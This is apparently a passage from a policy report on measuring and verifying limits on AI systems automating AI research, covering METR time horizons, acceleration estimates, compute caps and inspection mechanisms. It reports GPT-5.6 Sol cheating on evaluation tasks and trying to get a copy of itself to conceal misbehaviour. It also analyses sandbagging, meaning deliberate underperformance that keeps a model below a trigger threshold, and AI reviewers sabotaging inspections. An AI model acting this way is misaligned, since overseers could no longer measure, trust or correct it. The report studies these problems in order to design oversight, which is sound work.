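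| Acceleration | Current growth in capability compared with earlier growth | The developer, or an outsider with scores for its unreleased models | After months of new models |

The faster measures provide less evidence about whether AI is changing the pace of AI development. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes in *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure or forecast automated research. Most of that evidence is what companies choose to release.

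### Benchmark tasks

CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data from a published paper and tests whether it can rerun everything and get the same results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, meaning their scores were too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports more widely that tests meant to stay difficult for years are saturating in months. A test could easily saturate before a legislature writes a score on it into law.

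Open-ended projects are harder to saturate and more like real research. Fist and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. Over a similar period of five to seven days, the models achieved a 97 percent improvement and two human researchers achieved 23 percent. However, the experiment covered only one problem, which had a numerical score, and a research director often has to choose between projects long before anyone can score them.

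Even a perfect benchmark would only measure what a model can do in a test. Anthropic accepts that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, because the speedup also depends on how a company uses its models.

### A 40-hour trigger

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than a benchmark score. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR then calculates the model's time horizon, which is how long people would need for tasks the model can complete half the time.

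In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

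| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Would it meet a 40-hour trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given | Yes |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about 4.6 doublings. If time horizons double every seven months, the rate that Fist and colleagues cite, the choice of scoring rule shifts the result by the equivalent of about 32 months of progress. If they double every four months, the shift is equivalent to about 18 months.

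A law could specify the scoring rule in advance, but the result could still be wrong, because a stolen answer doesn't show whether the model can do the task. Under METR's usual rule, each detected cheat also lowers the score, so a developer that wanted to stay below the trigger would benefit from a model that cheats a lot. Evaluators could fix the bugs and repeat the tests, although METR believes the wording of instructions also affects how often models cheat.

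METR's tasks are also too short for a 40-hour trigger. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which it described as near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Longer tasks take a lot of labour to prepare. Having three people each try fifty 40-hour tasks would take 150 working weeks, or about three years of one person's work.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a reasonable way to judge one model, but a legal trigger should not depend much on the trend, because the trigger's purpose is to detect when progress departs from that trend.

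### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's own AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

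In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate them.

The index does not show how much faster the research goes. Suppose its percentages matched the time that each kind of work used to take, and Claude now did the work it leads instantly:

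- If all other work took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast.
- If Claude also halved the time for the 64 percent of work on which it collaborates, research would go 1 ÷ (0.32 + 0.10) ≈ 2.4 times as fast.

The same 26 percent is therefore compatible with a small or a large gain, even before considering whether a shortage of chips is delaying experiments.

A trigger based on this index would also be easy to avoid. A company could keep work out of AL5 by having an employee approve each result, or keep it out of AL4 by dividing large tasks into small ones with detailed instructions. The index is more useful as a warning. It rose from almost nothing to a quarter of the work in six months, so a regulator who read it once a year might miss most of the change.

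Other companies describe their progress in different terms. OpenAI defined its automated research intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). An auditor could accept OpenAI's claim and still question whether its agents "lead" research in Anthropic's sense.

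### Acceleration

The speed of progress is the measure closest to what most people fear about automated research, and Anthropic's policy already has a threshold at a doubling of that speed. People disagree about whether Anthropic has reached it.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made research less than twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used the private figures to calculate 1.97 for one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July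 was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

No existing method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR later used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as earlier growth, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

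The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 when the newest unreleased models were excluded. A regulator who saw only public models would learn of an acceleration late.

METR also has doubts about the index itself, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster. METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). A law that required AI by itself to double the pace would then not apply, while one that counted all causes might.

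#### Slow readings

Acceleration takes time to detect. Suppose a company's pace of research doubled overnight and evaluators measured its average pace over the previous twelve months. After six months they would calculate 1.5 times the old pace, because half their data would come from before the change. They would calculate the full doubling only after a year, when the company would already have made as much progress as it used to make in two years.

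A shorter period would help, but fewer models would fall within it, so the result would be less certain. The assessment also takes time. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. If a company's pace of progress had doubled, it would make as much progress in eleven weeks as it used to make in about five months.

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is faster but unreliable. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers such polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for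 its sample size, question design and framing, and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

#### Evidence that outsiders can check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that revealing what drives the acceleration would help other developers speed up too.

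His reason justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator. To order a halt based on an acceleration estimate, a government would need its own access to the data, and so would whoever heard the company's appeal. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", so published figures would not be an adequate substitute.

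### Why a low score proves little

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests establish a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with different instructions or tools.

Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which initially exploited 5 percent of the memory flaws in a security test. Other researchers then gave the model better scaffolding, the software and tools around it, without retraining it. It exploited 71 percent of the flaws on the first attempt, and all of them when allowed several attempts. The difference came entirely from elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance.

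For a trigger, a high score is therefore much better evidence than a low one. A regulator can compensate by setting the trigger below the level that causes concern. Suppose the regulator worries about an 80-hour time horizon and sets the trigger at 40 hours. If horizons double every four months and an assessment takes eleven weeks, the regulator has about six weeks left to impose duties. Barnett and Thiergart add that the margin may be smaller than evaluators expect, or may not exist, because a warning sign and the dangerous ability can appear together.

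Research ability is in one way easier to measure than hacking or biological knowledge, because the developer wants to use it. Its engineers have a strong reason to find the best tools and instructions for their own work. Inspectors who watched how the company used a model might therefore discover abilities that a formal test had missed, though by then the model would already be doing research.

### Sandbagging

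A model or its developer might also keep the score low on purpose, which is called sandbagging. This can be hard to notice because a trigger has a fixed threshold. If duties begin when a model completes at least 15 of 30 long tasks, a model able to complete 18 could stay below the threshold by deliberately failing four of them. A model of the same ability that was not sandbagging, with an independent 60 percent chance of completing each task, would score 14 or lower about one time in ten, so the score alone would not look suspicious.

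A model can sandbag without its developer's help only if it recognises that it is being tested. METR observed substantial awareness of testing in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These observations show that the model has some of the abilities it would need to sandbag, but they don't show that it did so, and its cheating was an attempt to score higher.

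METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected this fairly obvious behaviour. METR would worry more if a later model appeared much better behaved, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators cannot tell whether a model has done this by testing it before release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

#### Would fine-tuning expose it?

One reply is that evaluators could train the model further on research tasks and reward success, which would push a model that had been holding back to use its full ability. Auditors could also inspect the original training for data or rewards that taught the model to fail.

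Barnett and Thiergart agree that fine-tuning might work where people can supply good examples. It fails for superhuman abilities, because people can't supply examples of work they can't do. This objection is weaker for automated research than for some other dangers. Most proposed triggers concern work that people already do, such as the work of a mid-career engineer or a whole research team, and companies have years of code and experiments to use as examples. Fine-tuning might also teach the model something new instead of revealing what it could already do, but that matters little if the developer could easily give it the same training.

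The reply is weaker for research taste. The value of choosing one experiment over another may become clear only after months of work, so evaluators would have few examples and slow feedback. Rewarding success can also teach a model to cheat, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated even without such encouragement from METR. Auditors who saw all the training data and code would probably catch a developer that had deliberately taught its model to fail, but they might find nothing if the model had developed the habit by itself.

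Fine-tuning and audits would therefore expose much of the sandbagging that matters for a trigger at or below human ability, if evaluators had enough access. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR's list of the access it received does not include fine-tuning or the training data.

### Rules that need no measurement

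A regulator could avoid these problems by basing duties on something easier to observe. Scher lists limiting chips to approved models as one way to verify research restrictions. If the approved list contained only models from before a certain date, inspectors would not need to know how capable any model was. But the rule would exclude harmless new models along with dangerous ones, and adding any new model to the list would require the tests that the rule was meant to avoid. The AI Futures Project's nine-month age rule lets newer models in automatically, but it lets in dangerous ones too.

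Duties could also begin when a company's research agents use more than a set amount of compute. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint, so companies can evidently track this activity. An auditor would still have to separate research from customer service. The amount of compute used would not reflect improvements in the agents, since a better model can do more research with the same compute.

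A stricter option is to assume that every large new model can automate research until its developer proves that it cannot. This removes the benefit of sandbagging, because a low score would no longer exempt anyone. But if Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests cannot establish an upper bound, no developer could prove this. The duties would then apply to every model above the size limit, so the capability trigger would work as a compute threshold.

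## Whether two limits are harder to evade than one

Evaluators can underestimate a model's capabilities, and inspectors can miss chips. The main argument for using both limits is that a developer who gets past one will probably be caught by the other.

If each check misses 40 percent of violations and the misses are independent, both checks will miss the same violation 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Further independent safeguards would reduce this quickly. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which ten independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, so all ten fail together one time in ten billion.

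### When both checks fail together

Safeguards are rarely independent. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or weakness defeats several safeguards at once. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose three redundant hydraulic lines all ran through the same part of the fuselage, which an accident destroyed.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let m be the share of violations that each check misses, and β the share of those misses that have a common cause. Then:

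- both checks miss ≈ βm + ((1 − β)m)²

With m at 40 percent, the results are:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Violations that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| A quarter | 19% |
| Half | 24% |
| Three-quarters | 31% |
| All | 40% |

If every miss has a cause common to both checks, the second check adds nothing. Even a small overlap makes joint failure much more likely in the example of the ten safeguards. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures came from a shared cause, all ten would fail together about one time in a hundred.

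The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, helps maintain a database of common-cause failures at nuclear plants, from which analysts estimate figures like β. No such record exists for AI agreements, so any value of β for them is a guess. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, find that redundancy generally makes failure less likely, but that identical parts can share a design error. A compute cap and a capability trigger at least work differently, since one relies on counting operations and the other on testing models, but both require inspectors to know where the chips and models are.

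### Four ways around the limits

| Case | Would a per-run cap catch it? | Would a capability trigger catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| An undeclared data centre | No | No |
| Work split into small runs | No | Yes, if evaluators test the resulting model |
| Capability copied from another developer's model | No | Yes, if evaluators test the copy |
| A model that hides its ability | Only if its training exceeded the cap | No |

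#### An undeclared data centre

Inspectors cannot count operations on chips they have not found, or test a model they do not know exists. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They cannot rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At the speed MIRI assumes, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours.

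Combining several search methods helps with large sites but much less with small ones. Satellite and aerial searches both look for unusual cooling equipment, and electricity records reveal a heavy, constant load. All of these signs fade as a facility shrinks, so small size can make all the methods fail together.

#### Work split into small runs

A per-run compute cap does not cover progress made through many small experiments. The capability trigger still applies if evaluators test the resulting model, but whether they do depends on how the regulator combines the two limits. If only developers with large runs face evaluation, splitting the work into small runs evades both limits. A rule that applies when either limit is crossed avoids this, provided that evaluators also test developers whose runs are small.

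#### Capability copied from another model

A developer can train its model on the answers of a more capable one, which is called distillation, or obtain a stolen copy of the more capable model. Both take much less compute than developing the original. Aguirre's method would count the original's compute toward a distilled model's total, but only if inspectors could establish where the training data came from. Scher notes that methods for verifying training data need more research before anyone can rely on them.

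An evaluator who tests a stolen copy of a model can measure its ability without knowing its origin. But if the thieves run it on hidden chips, neither limit helps. Scher thinks AI companies' security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.

#### A model that hides its ability

Evaluators may not notice when a model deliberately underperforms. A compute cap still limits how large such a model can be, although it does not reveal the hidden ability. Both limits fail if the model becomes a capable researcher with less compute than the cap allows.

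Scher gives an example of a rule that would make evasion harder by limiting code to 5 percent of a model's training data and requiring the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. A model can fail a test on purpose, but it cannot change the proportion of code in its training data. The rule would also prohibit many useful coding models.

If AI systems do the inspecting, hidden ability could cause both limits to fail. Scher suggests having AI systems review companies' code, but warns that a reviewing model might try to sabotage the process. Honest models can also make the same mistakes as each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research showing that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A regulator that used one model both to review training code and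 to grade capability tests could miss violations of both limits because of a single blind spot.

### Violators choose their route

The overall miss rate depends on what violators do. Consider ten attempted violations:

- Four are careless, and both checks catch them.
- Two use small runs or copied capability, and only the trigger catches them.
- Two involve an oversized model that hides its ability, and only the cap catches them.
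- Two take place in hidden data centres, and neither check catches them.

Each check misses four of the ten violators, and two evade both checks. But if all ten used hidden data centres, both checks would miss all of them.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) explains that security is harder to design than protection against accidents, because an intelligent attacker may think of something that the designers did not. A regulator should therefore focus more on the easiest remaining way to evade both limits than on their average miss rate.

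By that standard, a second limit can still help, but it is a serious obstacle only to violators who need a lot of compute. Splitting work and copying a model cost little, whereas a hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s would need about $300 million worth of chips at 2025 prices. A site with 100 H100s would need only about $3 million worth and could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under five months.

### Hidden research may need declared chips

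Scher describes how inspectors could discover research they had missed earlier. A secret project can test ideas on a few chips, but many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale. The project would want large clusters to find out which ideas still work at that scale and to benefit from them. Under an agreement, most large clusters would be declared and monitored, so a code check like the one in MIRI's draft could reveal the new methods.

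Suppose inspectors miss 90 percent of small hidden laboratories but only 40 percent of new methods used on declared clusters. A project that develops a method in a hidden laboratory but needs a declared cluster to use it then escapes both checks 36 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.4). The second check lowers the evasion rate from 90 to 36 percent because hiding the laboratory doesn't hide the method when someone uses it on a declared cluster.

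An unexplained gain on capability tests gives inspectors another reason to investigate, though Scher cautions that it would not prove a violation.

Scher acknowledges that the code check cannot stop a project that does both its research and training on hidden chips. In the example above, such a project would still escape 90 percent of the time.

Automation makes this limitation more serious. Today a secret project needs skilled researchers as well as chips, and some of those researchers might reveal it. Scher points out that once AI systems can do the research, such a project needs only compute.

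### When extra safeguards backfire

After 11 September 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, and each could apply to inspectors and developers under a layered regime.

#### Shared failures

An additional guard may be working for the attackers. Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* retells Sagan's comparison with an aircraft, in which two extra engines make it less likely that all the engines will stop, but more likely that one will explode and bring down the plane.

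A capability trigger gives more outsiders access to powerful models. If an evaluator were a spy, the inspection could lead to the theft of an automated researcher. A regulator can reduce this danger by having evaluators work inside the developer's secure facilities, though the evaluators would then depend more on the company they are inspecting.

#### Shirking

People tend to try less hard when they expect someone else to do the job. Norman gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, although more than 100 people had helped review it. An inspector who counts FLOP might approve a suspicious run because evaluators will test the model later. The evaluators might accept a borderline score because the cap will restrict the next model.

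Sagan's illustration uses research on witnesses to a crime. A single witness calls the police 75 percent of the time, and each further witness makes any one person 15 percentage points less likely to call. If inspectors behaved the same way, one working alone would miss 25 percent of violations, while each of two would miss 40 percent. Together, the two would miss 16 percent if their misses were independent, but about 24 percent if half of the misses had a common cause, which is almost as many as one inspector would miss alone.

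Bunn shows that the result depends heavily on the assumed numbers, for which no public data exist. If each additional guard instead reduced everyone's effectiveness by 15 percent, two inspectors with independent misses would together miss only about 13 percent.

#### Overcompensation

Safer conditions encourage people to take more risks, as when drivers with seat belts go faster. Supporters of a layered regime who, like Aguirre, accept a looser cap in return for other duties openly plan a similar trade. If a second limit reduced missed violations from 40 to 24 percent, the benefit would disappear once the average missed violation did about 1.7 times as much harm as before. A loose cap may still be worth having for other reasons, but a regulator cannot count the full reduction in missed violations as extra safety.

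Norman adds a fourth problem: dedicated workers defeat safeguards that get in the way of their work, for example by propping open locked doors. AI researchers who needed two approvals for every experiment might divide their work into pieces that needed neither, without intending anything dangerous. Inspectors would then find it harder to tell them apart from people trying to evade the rules.

#### How strong is the argument?

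In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's reasons in a computer simulation of a guard force. With shared failures, adding guards improved security at first and then reduced it, because managers could not supervise all the new guards and more infiltrators got in. Neither shirking nor overcompensation caused a decline alone, but shirking wasted effort and made the effect of infiltrators worse, and overcompensation left the system vulnerable to a decline. The remedy is to increase the capacity to supervise guards along with their number. The simulation uses assumed values, so it shows that these effects are possible but not how large they are.

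Bunn regards Sagan's article as a warning to think carefully rather than proof that more guards do harm. A larger guard force also makes some protections possible, such as a rule that nobody may do a critical task alone. MIRI's draft already has a version of this rule, which requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a monitored run. Rivals are less likely to shirk, since neither side trusts the other to do the checking.

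Bunn also recommends collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to enter a nuclear site. An AI regulator could do the same by asking a cooperative developer to plant harmless violations, then counting how many the compute inspectors missed, how many the evaluators missed, and how many both missed. These counts would give a measured value for β, but it would probably be too low, because people shirk less when they know someone is testing them.

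### Effort moves to whatever is not limited

Developers can weaken a limit without breaking any rule. When a limit constrains them, they have a reason to put more effort into whatever it doesn't cover. They might work on research agents if the limit is a per-run compute cap, or develop algorithms to use later if it applies to finished models.

A second limit helps only if it covers the work that the first one encourages. For example, under a per-run compute cap and a trigger based on model scores, a developer that had reached both limits could still run thousands of research agents to improve its algorithms, as long as it did not train a better model with them. Either a trigger based on how much research AI systems do or a cap on total research compute would close this gap.

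Not all of the effort would move elsewhere. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would withdraw. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to a yearly gain of between 1 and 12 percent. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and it depends heavily on whether people or AI systems do the research. The threat of prison does not deter an AI system, and a few people willing to break the law could run many copies of one.

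### Which violators would a second limit catch?

Of the three kinds of likely violator that Scher distinguishes, a second limit would be most useful against established AI companies, which regulators know well and which generally obey the law. These companies are more likely to exploit the wording of a rule than to build a secret data centre. A company that divided its training into small runs would still have to submit the resulting model for testing, and a company whose model scored suspiciously low on the tests would still have to keep its next model under the cap. The benefit depends on having separate teams of inspectors and a rule that applies when a company crosses either limit. If one limit applied only to models that had crossed the other, or if both relied on the same inspection system, one trick could defeat both.

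Against a secret government project, the second limit would add little unless the project needed declared chips. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be more useful, because they can discover a project without finding its data centre. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A government worried mainly about secret projects should probably fund this kind of detection before a second limit.

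The remaining group is academics and other researchers with few resources, some of whom might continue for ideological reasons. Their experiments would be too small to reach the cap, and evaluators would not know their models existed. Scher expects them to progress slowly, if at all, unless they find an entirely new approach to AI. Some might publish their results, so inspectors who read new research could find these researchers without relying on either limit.

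## What a second limit adds to the work of verification

A second limit makes new work for inspectors only where they must prove something that the first limit did not require. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the proof of compliance into four claims:

- Declared work happened as the developer described it.
- That work followed the rules.
- Declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
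- Nobody has a large undeclared cluster.

A party that wants to cheat needs to get only one false claim past the inspectors, so an agreement is roughly as strong as the claim they check least reliably.

### What inspectors must prove

The simplest compute cap limits how much computing power someone may own. To enforce it, inspectors collect declarations of ownership and look for undeclared clusters, but they don't need to know what the chips are used for. Most proposals cap training runs or research instead, so inspectors must also learn what the chips ran and how much they computed.

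To verify a capability trigger, inspectors must show that the tested model is the developer's most capable one and that evaluators had enough access to bring out its full ability. They must also show that the developer uses its models internally as declared.

| What inspectors must prove | Cap on chips owned | Cap per training run | Cap on total research compute | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
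| Nobody has a large hidden cluster | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Declared chips did only declared work | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many operations each job used | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which jobs were AI research | No | No | Yes | Yes, if duties depend on how a company uses a model |
| The tested model is the most capable one | No | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluators brought out its full ability | No | No | No | Yes |

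The extra work therefore depends on which cap a government already has. If it checks total research compute, a trigger adds little except the capability tests. If it only counts chips, a trigger would require inspectors to start checking what every large data centre does. A government that could properly verify a trigger would only need to add a count of operations to enforce a per-run cap.

Verifying one limit also helps to verify the other. Inspectors with a complete list of large training runs can check that a developer has not withheld its best model from the evaluators. But Baker and colleagues design their methods for work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. At the speed MIRI assumes, 2,000 H100s running for 60 days perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times MIRI's cap on training and a hundred times its limit on further training. The methods suit Aguirre's cap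 of 10²⁷ FLOP much better. They could also miss the fine-tuning that turns a known model into a capable researcher.

Claims about internal use are the hardest to check from outside, and American law so far does little to help. CSET notes that existing transparency laws do not focus on signs of progress in automating AI research. According to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether they involved internal use. Someone would still have to verify both the summaries and the incident reports.

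### Sorting 28 mechanisms

Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research and groups them by target. The table keeps those groups and also sorts the methods by which limit each would mainly help verify, assuming a per-run compute cap.

| Target | Both limits | Mainly the cap | Mainly the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown targets; interviews; international search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations | None | None |
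| Declared organisations (12) | AI-assisted code review; resident auditors; attestations signed by several employees; advance registration of research plans; education of researchers; records on request | Monitoring of chip design tools; monitoring of chip factories; review before publication | Capability evaluations; monitoring software on work devices; controlled workplaces |
| Declared chips (5) | Monitoring of chip activity for forbidden experiments | Review of training for new methods; review of training data | Monitoring of what models are asked and answer; restricting chips to approved models |
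| Non-proliferation (3) | None | Protecting algorithms and data | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread |

Fifteen mechanisms serve both limits, six mainly serve the cap and seven mainly serve the trigger. A cap needs more verification work than this list shows, because Scher leaves locating chips to other researchers. Most of the six cap mechanisms exist to stop better chips, algorithms or data from increasing what each permitted FLOP can achieve.

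A government that has all 21 mechanisms for verifying a per-run cap would add seven more. MIRI's draft already includes capability evaluations, so its sponsors would add six. Under a cap on total research compute, inspectors would also need to monitor models' prompts and responses, because the compute that research agents use counts toward the total.

The trigger's column is short, but it contains some of the most intrusive mechanisms in the catalogue. Inspectors would monitor what a model does by running classifiers on every prompt, tool call and answer. AI companies already do this to catch forbidden uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. It would be harder to prove to an outsider that the classifiers covered everything and that nobody had disguised the work. Monitoring software is also common in companies, but having outside inspectors oversee it on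 researchers' devices would be new. In a controlled workplace, researchers would have to leave their own phones and computers outside.

Scher considers whistleblowing, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed attestations straightforward to set up. A 2002 American law already makes chief executives certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for lying. Other precedents are less encouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any site in a member country at short notice, but no country has ever used this right. The nearest equivalent to restricting chips to approved models is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record.

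### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues arrange more than 20 mechanisms into six layers. In principle, each layer could verify all four claims on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the code and data they ran | Current chips are probably not secure enough, and replacing them may be necessary |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work | Some versions fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
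| Analogue sensors | Devices measure power use and other physical signs, while trusted chips rerun parts of the declared work | Technical problems remain, and someone must build the sensors and trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready, but dependent on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Ready, but dependent on how well people can lie |
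| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | In use for other treaties, but hard for third countries to check |

The technical layers would be expensive as well as late. Intel reported 55 weaknesses discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting computations. Replacing four million H100s because of similar flaws would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 per chip. Taps and sensors avoid that expense, but precise results might require one for nearly every AI chip, or millions of devices. Inspectors could use far fewer, such as one sensor per rack, if they accepted that more undeclared work would go undetected within the margin of error.

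Plan A allows one to two years to prepare its monitoring technology. That looks optimistic, because barely 50 people worldwide work in the field, according to IFP. Until the technology exists, governments would have to rely on the three layers that depend on people.

Automation could leave a secret project with far fewer possible informers just as a trigger came into effect. By comparison, Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, and OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. They also suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to report violations. A violator could remove that training, but would need someone to do it, and that person might report the violation.

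#### Hidden chips again

The most difficult task in verification is finding existing chips in hidden sites, and a second limit doesn't change that. Koopmanschap and Barten examine what happens to enforcement as a compute threshold falls and violators need fewer chips. They think this search would fail first, while governments could still control known sites, if necessary by cutting the power. Governments could also still track new chips, because only three firms make the fast memory that these chips need and one firm makes the most advanced lithography machines.

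Epoch AI traced most of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners, but the data centres it identified held only 15 percent of them. It was looking only for large sites, so a government could do better. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones mainly at the start of the agreement. That search would help verify both limits, and adding a trigger would require almost no extra searching.

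### What inspections would reveal

Rivals learn little they can use from a declaration that a company owns 50,000 chips in a certain town. An enemy could use the list of sites to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. Declarations of what the chips run are much more sensitive because they could include a model's weights, training data and training code, which are the most valuable things an AI company has.

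Baker and colleagues propose testing this material without letting anyone take it away. The inspecting side would supply and secure the chips in a small cluster, and the inspected side would control everything that left the room. The chips would run an agreed test and might report only whether the developer had complied. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a related approach with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, using security features in chips to run confidential safety evaluations.

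A yes-or-no answer works well for a compute cap, because the total is either over the limit or not, but less well for a capability trigger. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging will want to read the model's reasoning, change the instructions and run new tests based on earlier results. Each step reveals more information, so more thorough testing makes secrets harder to protect. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could contain an important algorithm. Between rival states, even a bare "yes" would be valuable intelligence, since it would reveal that the other side had a model capable of automating AI research.

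### One team of auditors for both limits

Much of this extra work disappears if the same people enforce both limits. For regulation within the United States, the AI Futures Project thinks auditors based inside AI companies would be enough, provided the government punished violations. These auditors could check how much compute served customers and that the company was not training on those customers' data. They could also see the results of tests on unreleased models and judge which uses of a model counted as AI research.

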